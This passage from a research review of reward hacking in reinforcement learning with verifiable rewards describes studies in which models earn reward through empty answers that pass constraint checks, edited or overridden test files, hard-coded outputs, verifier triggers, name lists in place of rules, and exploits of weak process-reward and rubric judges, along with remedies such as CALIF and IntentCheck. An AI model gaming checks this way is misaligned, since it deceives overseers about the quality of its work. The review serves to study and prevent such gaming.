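A constraint can compete with the request, so a worse answer isn't always a sign of gaming. If each word of a summary must begin with the next letter of the alphabet, the summary will be worse however hard the model tries. Pyatkin and colleagues checked IFBench's prompts by hand to avoid cases where a model could satisfy only the request or only the constraint, but milder conflicts remain. The evidence for gaming is stronger when an answer is worse than it had to be to meet the constraint.

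One attempted remedy added a reward model trained on general preferences. A response that met at least one constraint gained 1 point if the reward model scored it above a threshold, and lost 0.5 otherwise. This brought the AlpacaEval 2 score back up to 31.6, but the IFBench score was only 30.

### Good scores for empty answers

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models that do well on IFBench also give good answers. Three strong judges rated from 1 to 10 how well each response answered the request, ignoring the constraints. Among current frontier models, those that met more constraints tended to answer the requests less well. They were not weaker models, since every model in a follow-up comparison gave good answers when the prompt had no constraints. Adding constraints reduced quality most in the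 models with the highest constraint scores.

In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro was asked for an explanation without any constraint and wrote a substantial answer, which the judges rated 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, its whole response was "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The program passed this response, but the judges rated it 2.00. It would count as a success on IFBench alone, and the evaluation company Artificial Analysis uses only IFBench's constraint score to measure instruction following.

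Comparing different companies' models can't show that training on such checks caused the problem. OLMo 3 allows a closer comparison because its developers released versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The earlier versions had been trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses. In all three before-and-after comparisons, the RLVR version met more constraints but gave lower-quality responses.

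OLMo 3 was also trained on other tasks, such as code, so the constraint checks may not explain the whole decline. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that removing the usual penalty on divergence from the base model did not lead to over-optimisation. The lower response quality suggests that some over-optimisation did occur on this task, though not necessarily because the penalty was removed.

### Five training runs

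Yoon and colleagues then trained five base models themselves, using 95,373 prompts from the public IFBench training data. Four were versions of Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models, with 1.7 or 4 billion parameters and with or without written reasoning before the answer. The fifth was the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3. The reward was the fraction of constraints met.

On IFBench, the average share of prompts on which a response met every constraint rose from 26.98% to 44.93%. Average response quality, this time scored by GPT-5.6 Sol alone, fell from 4.51 to 2.96, with declines for all five models.

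The rating method could explain part of this fall. The judge rated each response only as an answer to the request, so it might have marked down an odd format that the constraint required. But quality also fell by an average of 1.26 points on prompts where the base model had already passed the check, and there the base model had given better answers that met the constraint. On prompts where the policy newly learned to pass, quality fell by 2.05 points.

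One prompt asked the model to explain a piece of code without using any word more than five times. The base model gave a clear explanation that met the constraint, and the judge rated it 7. After training, the policy answered only "config", which also met the constraint but was rated 1. Constraints on word choice produced both the largest gains in constraint satisfaction and the largest losses in quality. Answers to these prompts also became much shorter, which makes it easier to avoid repeating a word.

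The damage varied by model. Yoon and colleagues tested the five policies on three other instruction-following benchmarks, whose rubrics cover content as well as form. The policies beat their base models in 14 of 45 comparisons. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 with reasoning improved on six of nine measures, while the 1.7-billion-parameter version without reasoning got worse on all nine. More capable models may be better able to satisfy the constraints and still answer the request, but five models are too few to establish this.

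### What the reward leaves out

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to identify the missing part of the reward. If $x$ is the request, $c$ the constraints and $y$ a response, then

$$P(y \mid x, c) \;\propto\; P(c \mid x, y) \times P(y \mid x)$$

They take the ideal response to be the one with the highest probability given both the request and the constraints. The constant of proportionality is the same for every response, so the ideal response maximises the product on the right. The first factor is the probability that the response satisfies the constraints, and the programs' verdicts stand in for it. The second is the probability of the response given the request alone, and the reward has no term for it. If the first probability is 1 for responses that meet every constraint and 0 for all others, the formula selects the most likely reply to the request among those that comply. "Config" meets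 the constraint but is a very unlikely reply to someone who wants an explanation of some code.

Bayes' rule is exact, but treating likelihood as a measure of quality is an assumption. A fluent false statement can be very likely. To estimate likelihood, Yoon and colleagues show the base model the request without its constraints and average the log-probability that it gives to each token, meaning each word or word fragment, of the response:

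$$\ell(y; x) = \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

They first tried rewarding this directly, with a bonus of up to 0.1 that grew with likelihood. For the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, the average log-probability rose from −1.50 to −0.68, so the typical probability of a token rose from about 22% to 51%. But response quality fell to 1.91, lower than with no bonus. The policy had learned to repeat itself. Once a phrase has appeared several times, the base model assigns a high probability to the next copy, so each repetition raises the average. Responses grew to more than three times their original length, and the share of distinct two-token sequences fell from 0.713 to 0.177.

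### Rewarding a range of likelihoods

Their final method, CALIF, rewards likelihood only within a range. Before training, the base model responds to each prompt once with its constraints and once without them. CALIF measures the likelihood of both responses given the request alone. The response written under the constraints sets a lower bound $\ell_0$, and the unconstrained response sets an upper bound $\ell_1$. If $r$ is the fraction of constraints met, the reward is

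$$R = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ r + 0.1 & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } r > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1 \end{cases}$$

A response below the range earns no bonus because it may answer the request less well than the base model did. A response above the range earns nothing because it is more predictable than the base model's free answer, which can be a sign of repetition. If the base model's two responses fall in the reverse order, there is no bonus, but the upper limit still applies.

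With three constraints, a relevant answer that meets all of them scores 1.1, an empty one that meets all of them scores 1, and a relevant answer that meets two scores about 0.77. The empty answer still beats a relevant one that misses a constraint. The bonus matters most when several responses meet the same number of constraints, because GRPO magnifies the small difference between them. This may explain why Yoon and colleagues preserved response quality as they varied the bonus from 0.001 to 1.

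Their results for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 without reasoning show the effect of each part:

| Training reward | Constraints satisfied (%) | Response quality | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 22.22 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Fraction of constraints met | 41.44 | 2.16 | 152 |
| With direct likelihood bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | 550 |
| CALIF without lower bound | 43.00 | 2.16 | 106 |
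| CALIF without upper bound | 30.67 | 3.51 | 780 |

Removing the lower bound brings back very short answers. Without the upper bound, answers become longer and worse, though less so than with the direct bonus.

Averaged over all five models, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction to 34.64% and left response quality at 4.59, close to where it started. The policies also beat their base models in 40 of the 45 comparisons on other benchmarks. However, CALIF achieved less than half the plain reward's gain in constraint satisfaction, and Pyatkin and colleagues' reward model had a similar drawback. The gap between CALIF and the plain reward overstates what a user would lose, because some of the plain reward's extra passes were answers like "config".

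A stronger penalty on divergence from the base model worked less well than CALIF. When Yoon and colleagues made it strong enough to restore response quality, constraint satisfaction rose by less than one percentage point. They also tried giving the bonus to responses that a judge rated highly. In tests on two of the models, a judge larger than the policy produced better response quality than CALIF but met fewer constraints. Part of this quality advantage arises because the judge used the same instructions in training as in the final evaluation. CALIF needs no extra model, but it depends on a base model that already answers the requests reasonably well.

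### Putting the content into the criteria

Another approach is to include the substance of the request in the list of checks. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks that ask for a document on a given topic, usually with an outline. Each constraint applies to one section. Programs check constraints such as language and keywords, and a judge checks content, such as whether a section on the Ice Hockey World Championships covers their origins. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 0.94 out of 1 on the outlined tasks, so it can follow constraints and supply content when the prompt lists both.

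Goldstein and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on IFTrain, whose checks are purely lexical, and on their own dataset, LIFT-Train. With IFTrain, the reward reached its maximum by step 180, while the median answer to test prompts shrank from 114 words to 28.5. By step 390, the median was 18 words, and 38% of the answers combined a high reward with fewer than 30 words. One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of the Chinese revolution of 1911–1912, with no word repeated more than four times. The model wrote the single word "China" and received full marks. With LIFT-Train, the median stayed between 389 and 533.5 words, and no high-scoring answer was under 30 words.

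The IFTrain run gave a reward of 1 if the response met every constraint and 1/256 otherwise. Yoon and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they rewarded the fraction of constraints met. Neither way of combining the constraint checks helped, because none of the constraints concerned the answer itself.

The content requirements may not be the only thing that kept LIFT-Train's answers healthy. Its tasks involve writing documents, which are naturally longer. Goldstein and colleagues therefore also trained on a version without outlines, in which constraints applied to the whole response as they do in IFTrain, and length again did not collapse. However, the topics still differed from IFTrain's, and only LIFT-Train gave partial credit.

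The LIFT-Train paper also argues that a response which met only the formal constraints would earn almost nothing under LIFT-Train. The scoring formula doesn't support this, because it groups keyword and language checks with the content requirements. In a task with no outline and equal numbers of these checks and content requirements, such a response could earn about half the reward. The policy could still gain the other half by writing about the topic, an incentive that IFTrain lacks. The judge was also lenient, accepting 45 of the 78 sections or other passages that human graders had rejected.

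Each reward mainly improved what it measured. IFTrain raised the IFBench score by 16 points, compared with 0.8 for LIFT-Train, while LIFT-Train raised the score on its own benchmark by almost 40 points, compared with 2.8 for IFTrain. On two outside benchmarks with broader requirements, IFTrain lowered scores by 1.8 and 0.8 points, and LIFT-Train raised them by 0.9 and 0.3. These differences are too small to show a large general benefit from LIFT-Train.

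### When every check must pass

*IFDecorator* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) started from a stricter reward than the fraction of constraints met. Programs checked the objective constraints, and a judge checked subjective ones, such as tone, with a short list of yes-or-no questions. A response earned the reward only if it passed every check. Researchers have also applied this rule, called conjunctive aggregation, to medical rubrics.

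The policy produced empty answers that still passed. One prompt required it to classify a restaurant review as positive or negative, using capital letters and italics. It replied with a meaningless line in capitals about "italic text" and did not classify the review. The judged criteria did little to prevent this because each covered a single constraint and the judge was told to disregard everything else, so a response could pass them all without any check on whether it had done the task.

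Guo and colleagues therefore added IntentCheck, a separate call to the judge to check whether the response fulfils the instruction's purpose, with no credit for partial success. The policy earns the reward only if the response passes this check and all the others.

To measure gaming, they also wrote "trip wires", test prompts that invite known shortcuts. If a prompt asks for a title inside double angle brackets and shows the word "title" as a placeholder, a program checks whether the response copies the placeholder instead of writing a title. Other trip wires detect dummy lists, trivial repetition and copied section markers. The trip wires aren't part of the reward, so training doesn't directly teach the policy to avoid triggering them. The hack rate is the share of these prompts on which the response uses at least one shortcut.

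IntentCheck reduced this rate from 14.53% to 7.60%. When only programs decided the reward, the rate peaked at 65.74%. A penalty on divergence from the base model did not prevent gaming, but even a 7-billion-parameter judge used for IntentCheck reduced it substantially. Training without IntentCheck would have looked better on IFEval scores alone, since it reached 90.0%, while the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models trained with IntentCheck scored 83.73% and 87.43%.

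The remaining 7.60% probably underestimates gaming, since a trip wire detects only the shortcuts its designers anticipated. A one-word answer like "China", for example, contains no copied placeholder or repeated text. The models trained with IntentCheck kept their general abilities, with almost no change in their average over 12 benchmarks. The 7-billion-parameter model also improved on FollowBench, an outside test of instruction following, from 52.0% to 56.1%. However, its score on content constraints fell from 57.6% to 48.8%, while its score on format constraints rose from 60.7% to 73.3%. The test has few prompts of each kind, so these figures are imprecise, but they suggest that the smaller model still learned form more readily than content.

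## Can code tests, answer checkers and step-by-step scores be gamed too?

Code tests and answer keys check an answer's substance as well as its form, and training on them has brought large gains in mathematics and programming. But they still reject some correct responses (false negatives) and accept some wrong ones (false positives). False positives matter more for gaming, because training reinforces them just as it reinforces correct responses. Some kinds of false positive remain a small, steady share of the responses the verifier accepts, while others come to make up most of them.

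### How wrong answers gain ground

Moya and colleagues analyse this with a simplified model of training in which the verifier never rejects a correct response. Let $p$ be the probability that the verifier accepts a response, and $q$ the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The probability of a correct response is then $p(1-q)$. Training raises $p$, but $q$ can rise too. If $p$ rises from 60% to 80% while $q$ rises from 20% to 50%, the probability of a correct response falls from 48% to 40%.

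They proved that the wrong share grows exactly when

$$(\bar s_H - \bar s_G)\cdot(\bar s_G - \bar s_N) + q\,\lVert \bar s_H - \bar s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

Here the gradients $\bar s_G$, $\bar s_H$ and $\bar s_N$ give the changes in the policy's parameters that most quickly raise the log-probability of correct, wrongly accepted and rejected responses respectively. The term with $q$ is never negative, and for given gradients it increases with the wrong share, so errors that are already common tend to become more common. The other term can have either sign, and is positive when the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour wrongly accepted responses over correct ones.

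In the simplest case, the policy chooses among three fixed responses, one of each type, and has a separate parameter for each. The left side of the condition is then $2q - 1$, so the wrong response gains share only if it already makes up more than half of what the verifier accepts. A language model uses the same parameters for many responses, which can move this threshold. In one of Moya and colleagues' simulations with shared parameters, correctness rose along with reward when the wrong share started at 10%. Correctness rose and then fell when the wrong share started at 30%, and fell throughout when it started at 50%.

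They also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and every prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The gap is so large partly because the researchers put the shortcut in every prompt and taught it to the model in advance, by making 30% of its earlier training examples wrong answers that the verifier would accept.

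The training record doesn't show which accepted answers are wrong. Suppose a verifier accepts a thousand programs. They might all be correct, or a third of them might fail on inputs that the tests omit, and a monitor restricted to the record could not distinguish these cases. Moya and colleagues proved that no correction based on the record alone, including penalties on movement away from the base model, can guarantee fewer wrong responses without also risking correct ones. A person can add the missing information by reading the programs or running one more test.

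### Random errors and learnable errors

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and found that the harm from a verifier's errors depends more on whether the policy can learn to trigger them than on how often they occur. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct, and systematic if it also depends on some other property of the response, such as its format or a keyword.

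Random errors mostly slow learning. If the verifier accepts a fraction $\rho^+$ of wrong responses and rejects a fraction $\rho^-$ of correct ones, correct responses earn more on average by

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

If a verifier has 20% false positives and 10% false negatives, wrong responses receive an average reward of 0.2 and correct ones 0.9. Training still pushes in the right direction, because the difference between them is 70% of what it would be with an error-free verifier. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.02% on a mathematics benchmark with the verdicts reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.85% with correct verdicts. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, so this calculation doesn't predict every case.

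Systematic errors can do far more damage. In arithmetic experiments that Gupta and Joshi describe, Egashira and colleagues (2026) made a verifier wrongly accept responses containing a particular trigger. Accuracy ended at 0.6% when the trigger was "python", compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier, and levelled off at 64.3% when the trigger was the opening word "Certainly". When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not learn to exploit it. The damage depended on how much reward the trigger brought and how often the policy produced it before training.

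Answer checkers for mathematics mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that at least 99% of the answers these checkers accept are right, but that they reject 7% to 14% of correct answers on average, often because of notation. Code tests more often err by accepting wrong programs, since a few tests can't cover every input. Both patterns have exceptions. For example, one mathematics checker accepts answers that are off by one whenever the true answer is 10,000 or more. The evidence also covers a narrow range of models, since 44 of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a policy used one from the Qwen family.

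*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two competing accounts of this research. In one, training is robust to false positives, and any gaming comes from habits the base model already had. In the other, training amplifies gaming. Experiments support each account under different conditions.

### Checkers with deliberate bugs

In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) tested verifiers by fuzzing them, which means running them on many deliberately awkward inputs. Ray wrote faulty verifiers for arithmetic answers, small Python functions and tool calls in JSON, a structured text format. For example, the arithmetic verifier accepted the first number anywhere in a response, and the code verifier accepted a program that only printed the expected output. The faulty verifiers accepted 83% of the wrong arithmetic responses, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs. Stricter versions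 accepted none of the same responses.

These rates are for bugs that Ray put in on purpose. In the same kind of test, math-verify, a widely used open-source checker, accepted 10 of 60 wrong responses. All 10 contained the right value in ordinary prose but did not mark it as the final answer, so they were wrong only under Ray's stricter rules.

Ray used two simple optimisers to choose among ready-made response templates, for arithmetic and tool calls only, and did not train a language model. With the faulty arithmetic verifier, one optimiser reached an average reward of 0.97 while only 17% of its choices were correct. With the strict verifier, the average reward was 0.91 and 91% of choices were correct. The templates already included the exploits, so these results provide little evidence about how often a language model would find them.

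Requiring a marked final answer cut the arithmetic verifier's false positives from 83% to 23%, and a tighter numerical comparison removed the rest. The tool-call verifier needed five extra checks to eliminate its false positives, including ones for argument values, unexpected fields and duplicate keys.

### Listing the examples instead of finding the rule

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains and asked for a short logical rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The ordinary verifier checks only whether the rule labels the given trains correctly, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. To detect this, the researchers renamed the trains and cars and checked the same rule again, which makes a list of names fail but doesn't affect a rule about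 red cars.

GPT-5 Nano produced such lists on 184 of the 250 hardest tasks, GPT-5 Mini on 59 when set to reason at length, and the full GPT-5 on one. Across tasks of all difficulties, GPT-5 Mini produced more than 80 when set to reason at length and none when set to reason briefly. Models without RLVR produced none.

Helff and colleagues conclude that the behaviour is specific to RLVR models. Their comparisons suggest that RLVR contributes, but can't separate its effect from other differences between models. OLMo 3.1, which had more RLVR than OLMo 3, produced 13 lists over 1,000 tasks, while the other two OLMo models they tested produced none despite RLVR training. The researchers also had to assume how OpenAI trained its models.

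A training experiment provides stronger evidence. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model for about 500 steps, one with the ordinary verifier and the other with the verifier that renames the objects. In the ordinary run, the training reward and the score under renaming rose together until about step 250. The reward then kept climbing while the score under renaming levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. In the other run, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment covers one kind of puzzle, with one reported run per verifier, but the runs differed only in the verifier.

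### Rewriting the tests

A policy that can edit its own tests can pass them without solving the problem. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small environment based on an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The policy can edit both its solution file and the test file. The training reward depends mainly on whether the test passes. A separate program, not used in training, checks whether the solution solves the original problem.

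Of the eight models trained in this environment by reinforcement learning alone, two learned to cheat. The other six got better at the game, although the loophole was open to them throughout. One of the two, Qwen2.5-3B, cheated in about 60% of its responses. It changed the target to a number it could reach and left the test unchanged.

The results changed when training began with examples from a stronger model. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept those that passed the test. About 1.2% of these had passed by cheating. After learning to imitate them, two models that had not cheated before, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, came to cheat in more than 96% of responses during reinforcement learning and became worse at solving the real problem. Qwen2.5-7B cheated by overriding the test, a method it copied from the examples. Llama-3.1-8B was trained on the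 same examples but hardly cheated.

The cheating also spread to other programming tasks. Among Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests of HumanEval, a standard coding benchmark, the share that a monitoring model judged to be cheating rose from 4% to 41%. These solutions hard-coded answers to the visible tests instead of overriding a test file, so the model had learned something more general than a single trick. The monitor's agreement with human labels was moderate to substantial, so the exact rates are somewhat uncertain.

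*Right in the Right Way* (2026) also reports that a policy trained on the test reward alone quickly learned to exploit it in this environment, where 10% of the demonstrations contained cheating. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples before imitation, cheating stayed near zero during reinforcement learning and correct solutions reached about 78%, more than with any other remedy they tried.

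### Weak tests in ordinary use

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied naturally occurring errors. MBPP, a public set of beginner programming tasks, has about three tests per task, and the extended version, MBPP+, adds about a hundred. Zhang trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 250 tasks, rewarding it with the original tests in one condition and only the added tests in the other. Each condition had five runs of 400 steps. Zhang fixed the main comparison in advance, including a margin of 1.5 percentage points for a meaningful loss.

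Training on the weak tests raised the training reward by an extra 8.37 points but made almost no difference to performance on new tasks. The model trained on the stronger tests scored 0.20 points higher there, with a statistical upper bound of 0.75 on the difference. Two other small models gave similar results.

On the tasks with weak tests, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the added tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. Zhang examined all 2,821 such programs from the main model and confirmed that about 48% were wrong. Most of the others had failed because of defects in the added tests or similar problems. False positives did not become more common as training went on, even in a run continued to 800 steps, and the untrained models already made the same mistakes. Zhang concludes that training with the weak tests left existing errors uncorrected but did not introduce new ones.

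The model had little opportunity to learn an exploit, since performance on new MBPP tasks rose by less than three points in either condition. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training. On the new tasks whose original tests were weak, the model trained on weak tests did 1.6 points worse. A few tasks accounted for most of this difference, and it did not clearly appear in the other models.

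The contrast with Helff and colleagues' experiment probably comes from how widely each error applies. A model that learns to list names can pass every train puzzle, whereas a program that happens to pass three weak tests usually helps with only one task. In the MBPP task that most persistently rewarded errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. The theory of Moya and colleagues allows for both outcomes, because an accepted error doesn't have to become more common.

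### Credit for some of the tests

A developer can reward code for the fraction of tests it passes or only for passing all of them. Khalifa et al. and Zhang used all-or-nothing test rewards, so their experiments can't show whether partial credit would have led to more gaming.

Partial credit can reward trivial programs. Suppose four of the ten tests for a sorting function use lists that are already in order. A program that returns its input unchanged scores 0.4, while a real attempt at sorting could score only 0.2 if a bug makes it fail eight tests. Under the all-or-nothing rule, both programs score 0.

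The all-or-nothing rule can make cheating more attractive when the task is hard. Suppose one program in a group of eight hard-codes the expected outputs and passes every test, while the seven honest programs each fail at least one. Under this rule, GRPO gives the cheating program an advantage of 2.65 and every honest one the same negative value. With partial credit, the honest programs might score 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3. The cheating program's advantage falls to 1.4, and the best honest program gets 1.0. But if all seven honest programs score 0.8, the cheating program's advantage is 2.65 again, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Partial credit weakens the incentive to cheat only when the honest programs differ in score.

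An experiment by Wu and Tang (2026) indirectly supports this concern. Their policy could overwrite its evaluator. Gupta and Joshi report that cheating developed most readily when reward for honest behaviour was scarce. In the instruction-following experiments, neither rule prevented empty answers.

Developers' reasons for choosing a reward rule can be weakly supported. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, chose a discrete reward for medical questions because a continuous one might let a model exploit small gains without really improving. For this they cite a survey of retrieval-augmented generation, a method of giving models documents to consult.

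### Format penalties in medical questions

Tarek and Beheshti's main concern was a policy that answers multiple-choice medical questions without showing proper reasoning. They asked it to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. Some responses simply announced the answer in the reasoning section, and others put the reasoning before the tags. The researchers added a penalty for each fault:

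$$R = 1.0\,R_{\text{answer}} - 0.5\,P_{\text{early answer}} - 0.3\,P_{\text{structure}}$$

A program calculates the early-answer penalty by measuring how closely the reasoning resembles phrases such as "the correct answer is". The structure penalty applies when too many words come before the reasoning tag.

They trained two 3-billion-parameter models on 1,000 questions and tested them on 200 more from the same source. For Qwen2.5, the penalties reduced the rate of these faults from 23% to 5%, while accuracy went from 34% to 40%, with a very wide margin of error. For Llama 3.2, faults fell from 11% to 6% and accuracy barely changed. On questions from another source, Llama had more faults and lower accuracy with the penalties than without them.

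These results show better compliance for Qwen, but not necessarily better reasoning. The fault rate comes from the same detectors that set the penalties, so a policy could lower it by rephrasing an early answer. Fifteen people without clinical expertise compared responses from the Llama model trained with penalties and the untuned Llama model. They preferred the trained model's responses 74 times and the untuned model's 25 times, but the survey questions were mainly about format. Two judge models rated the quality of the reasoning, and their ratings of the trained model were almost uncorrelated. One judge rated a response compliant even though it diagnosed salicylate poisoning in a patient whose salicylate level was normal.

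### Paying for each step

A checker that grades only the final answer can't distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky guess. Scoring every step is meant to fix this. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a single score for a whole solution penalises correct steps in failed attempts and reinforces wrong steps in successful ones. Its method assigns each rubric item to a particular step.

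Extra rewards along the way can change which behaviour is best. Ng, Harada and Russell established in 1999 how to avoid this. A designer gives every state $s$ a fixed number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, such as an estimate of how close a partial solution is to success. The extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount applied to later rewards. With rewards of this form, the policies that were best without the extra rewards remain best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that for any other form there is some task in which the extra rewards make a worse policy optimal.

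The guarantee holds because the intermediate potentials cancel. With $\gamma = 1$, a solution that starts at $s_0$ and ends at $s_T$ receives a total of $\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$, however many steps it takes. If the potential is zero once the response has ended, every solution to the same problem receives the same total, even if the potential is inaccurate.

Judged step scores don't have this form. A judge or model usually scores a step by whether it looks right, not by how much it changes a potential. A valid but useless step therefore earns a positive score that no later step takes back. Suppose each step that looks valid scores 0.9, a correct final answer earns 1 and the starting potential is 0.2:

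| Solution | Summed step scores plus answer reward | Potential-based rewards plus answer reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 3 steps | 3.7 | 0.8 |
| Correct, with 5 restatements added | 8.2 | 0.8 |
| Wrong, 8 steps that look valid | 7.2 | −0.2 |

Summing the step scores gives the long wrong solution a total almost twice that of the short correct one. *DeepSeekMath* standardises the scores first, so average steps add nothing to the total, but extra steps that score above average still increase it.

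### Process reward models

Many systems get step scores from a process reward model, a network trained to evaluate each step of a solution, whereas an outcome reward model scores the solution as a whole. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) explains that the labels used to train process reward models come either from human annotators, which is expensive, or from automated estimates of whether each step is correct.

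Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy on competition problems with step scores as its only reward. To avoid rewarding length, they used a single step's score from each process reward model. For the Skywork model they used the last step's score, which estimates the chance of success. For the Qwen model they used the lowest score, since that model looks for the first error.

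The policy gamed both models. With the Skywork model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With the Qwen model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. That policy had learned to write a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. The sentence contains no error, so its lowest step score was very high.

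Tiwari and colleagues tested what the Skywork model had rewarded by rephrasing the policy's solutions without changing their mathematics. The average reward had risen from 0.246 to 0.641 during training, and rephrasing reduced it to 0.472, so they attribute 43% of the gain to style. The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but it can't represent much real progress either, because accuracy stayed so low.

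In earlier tests, the Qwen model had looked safer than the smaller Skywork model. The researchers had searched for strings of words that would raise Qwen's score for flawed solutions and found none that worked reliably, while a similar search quadrupled Skywork's score. But policies given ordinary training exploited the Qwen model more completely, so resistance to such strings did not predict resistance to a policy that could change its whole answer.

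The experiment used very hard problems and a small policy, with no reward for the right answer, so honest improvement was hard. Process reward models can help in other settings, as they did in *DeepSeekMath*. Gupta and Joshi describe a compromise by Agrawal and colleagues, who consulted a process reward model only when every attempt at a problem had failed the answer check. This avoided the gaming seen when the process reward model supplied the main reward.

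### Scoring the whole derivation

*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) uses a different remedy, a Rubric Reward Model that scores the complete derivation against a rubric written for the particular problem. It targets "miracle steps", unjustified leaps to the right answer that an answer checker accepts because it checks only the result. The rubrics require a derivation to link its steps explicitly, check that a method's conditions hold, and rely on more than a pattern drawn from a few examples. They apply to any valid route to the answer, not only the one in a reference solution. Training with this reward cut miracle steps by 71%.

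Such a rubric requires certain parts of an argument, so it would fail the empty opening sentence that satisfied the Qwen process reward model. The rubrics also target miracle steps directly, so a fall in the number of miracle steps partly reflects success at what the reward measured. A learned model still scores whether the links between steps are sound, and a policy might learn to write links that only look convincing.

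## What happens when the judge credits criteria that were not met?

A policy can earn reward without improving if its judge credits criteria that the response did not meet. In one experiment with a weak judge, such mistakes grew to account for most of the policy's newly gained credit. A stronger judge still made mistakes but prevented this growth. Other researchers added a single known bias to an otherwise ordinary judge. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of eight settings, starting after 68 to 478 training steps.

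### The same training with two judges

Mahmoud and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical prompts and 19,800 science prompts, with rubrics from RubricHub. They trained the model twice in each field, changing only the judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper OpenAI model, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open model. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same responses on the same rubrics, so any difference between the panel's scores and the training judge's came from their verdicts on the criteria.

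Developers often choose a weak judge to save money, because the judge has to grade every response in training. In a similar experiment in *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) paid 20 times as much per word for their reference judge as for GPT-4o-mini.

Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues compared each judge with the panel's majority verdicts on the base model's responses:

| Field and judge | Agrees with panel | Wrongly credits | Wrongly rejects |
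|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Medicine, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

Both judges wrongly accept more often than they wrongly reject. Gupta and Joshi describe this as the usual pattern for rubric judges and for models that judge final answers.

The percentages are shares of all verdicts, so they understate how much of the credit is wrong. If the panel found that a set of responses met 300 of 1,000 medical criteria, then at the rates in the table GPT-4o-mini would credit 232 of those 300 and another 103 that the responses did not meet, so 31% of its credits would be wrong. For GPT-OSS-120B, 15% of credits would be wrong, even though 92% of its verdicts match the panel's.

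### Measuring what training adds

To see how wrong credits changed during training, Mahmoud and colleagues graded the policy's answers to 300 test prompts in each field every 25 steps. They looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit, and calculated the share of these, by weight, that the whole panel rejected. They call this the exploitation rate:

$$E = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, n_k\, u_k}{\sum_k w_k\, n_k}$$

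The sums cover every criterion of every test prompt. Criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$. The indicator $n_k$ is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and $u_k$ is 1 if all three panel models reject it. Each is 0 otherwise.

An invented rubric shows how the rate works:

| Criterion | Weight | Credited before | Credited now | Panel models that accept it |
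|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the likely cause | 5 | No | Yes | 3 |
| Explains the dose | 3 | No | Yes | 0 |
| Lists side effects | 2 | No | Yes | 1 |
| Arranges a follow-up | 4 | Yes | Yes | 0 |

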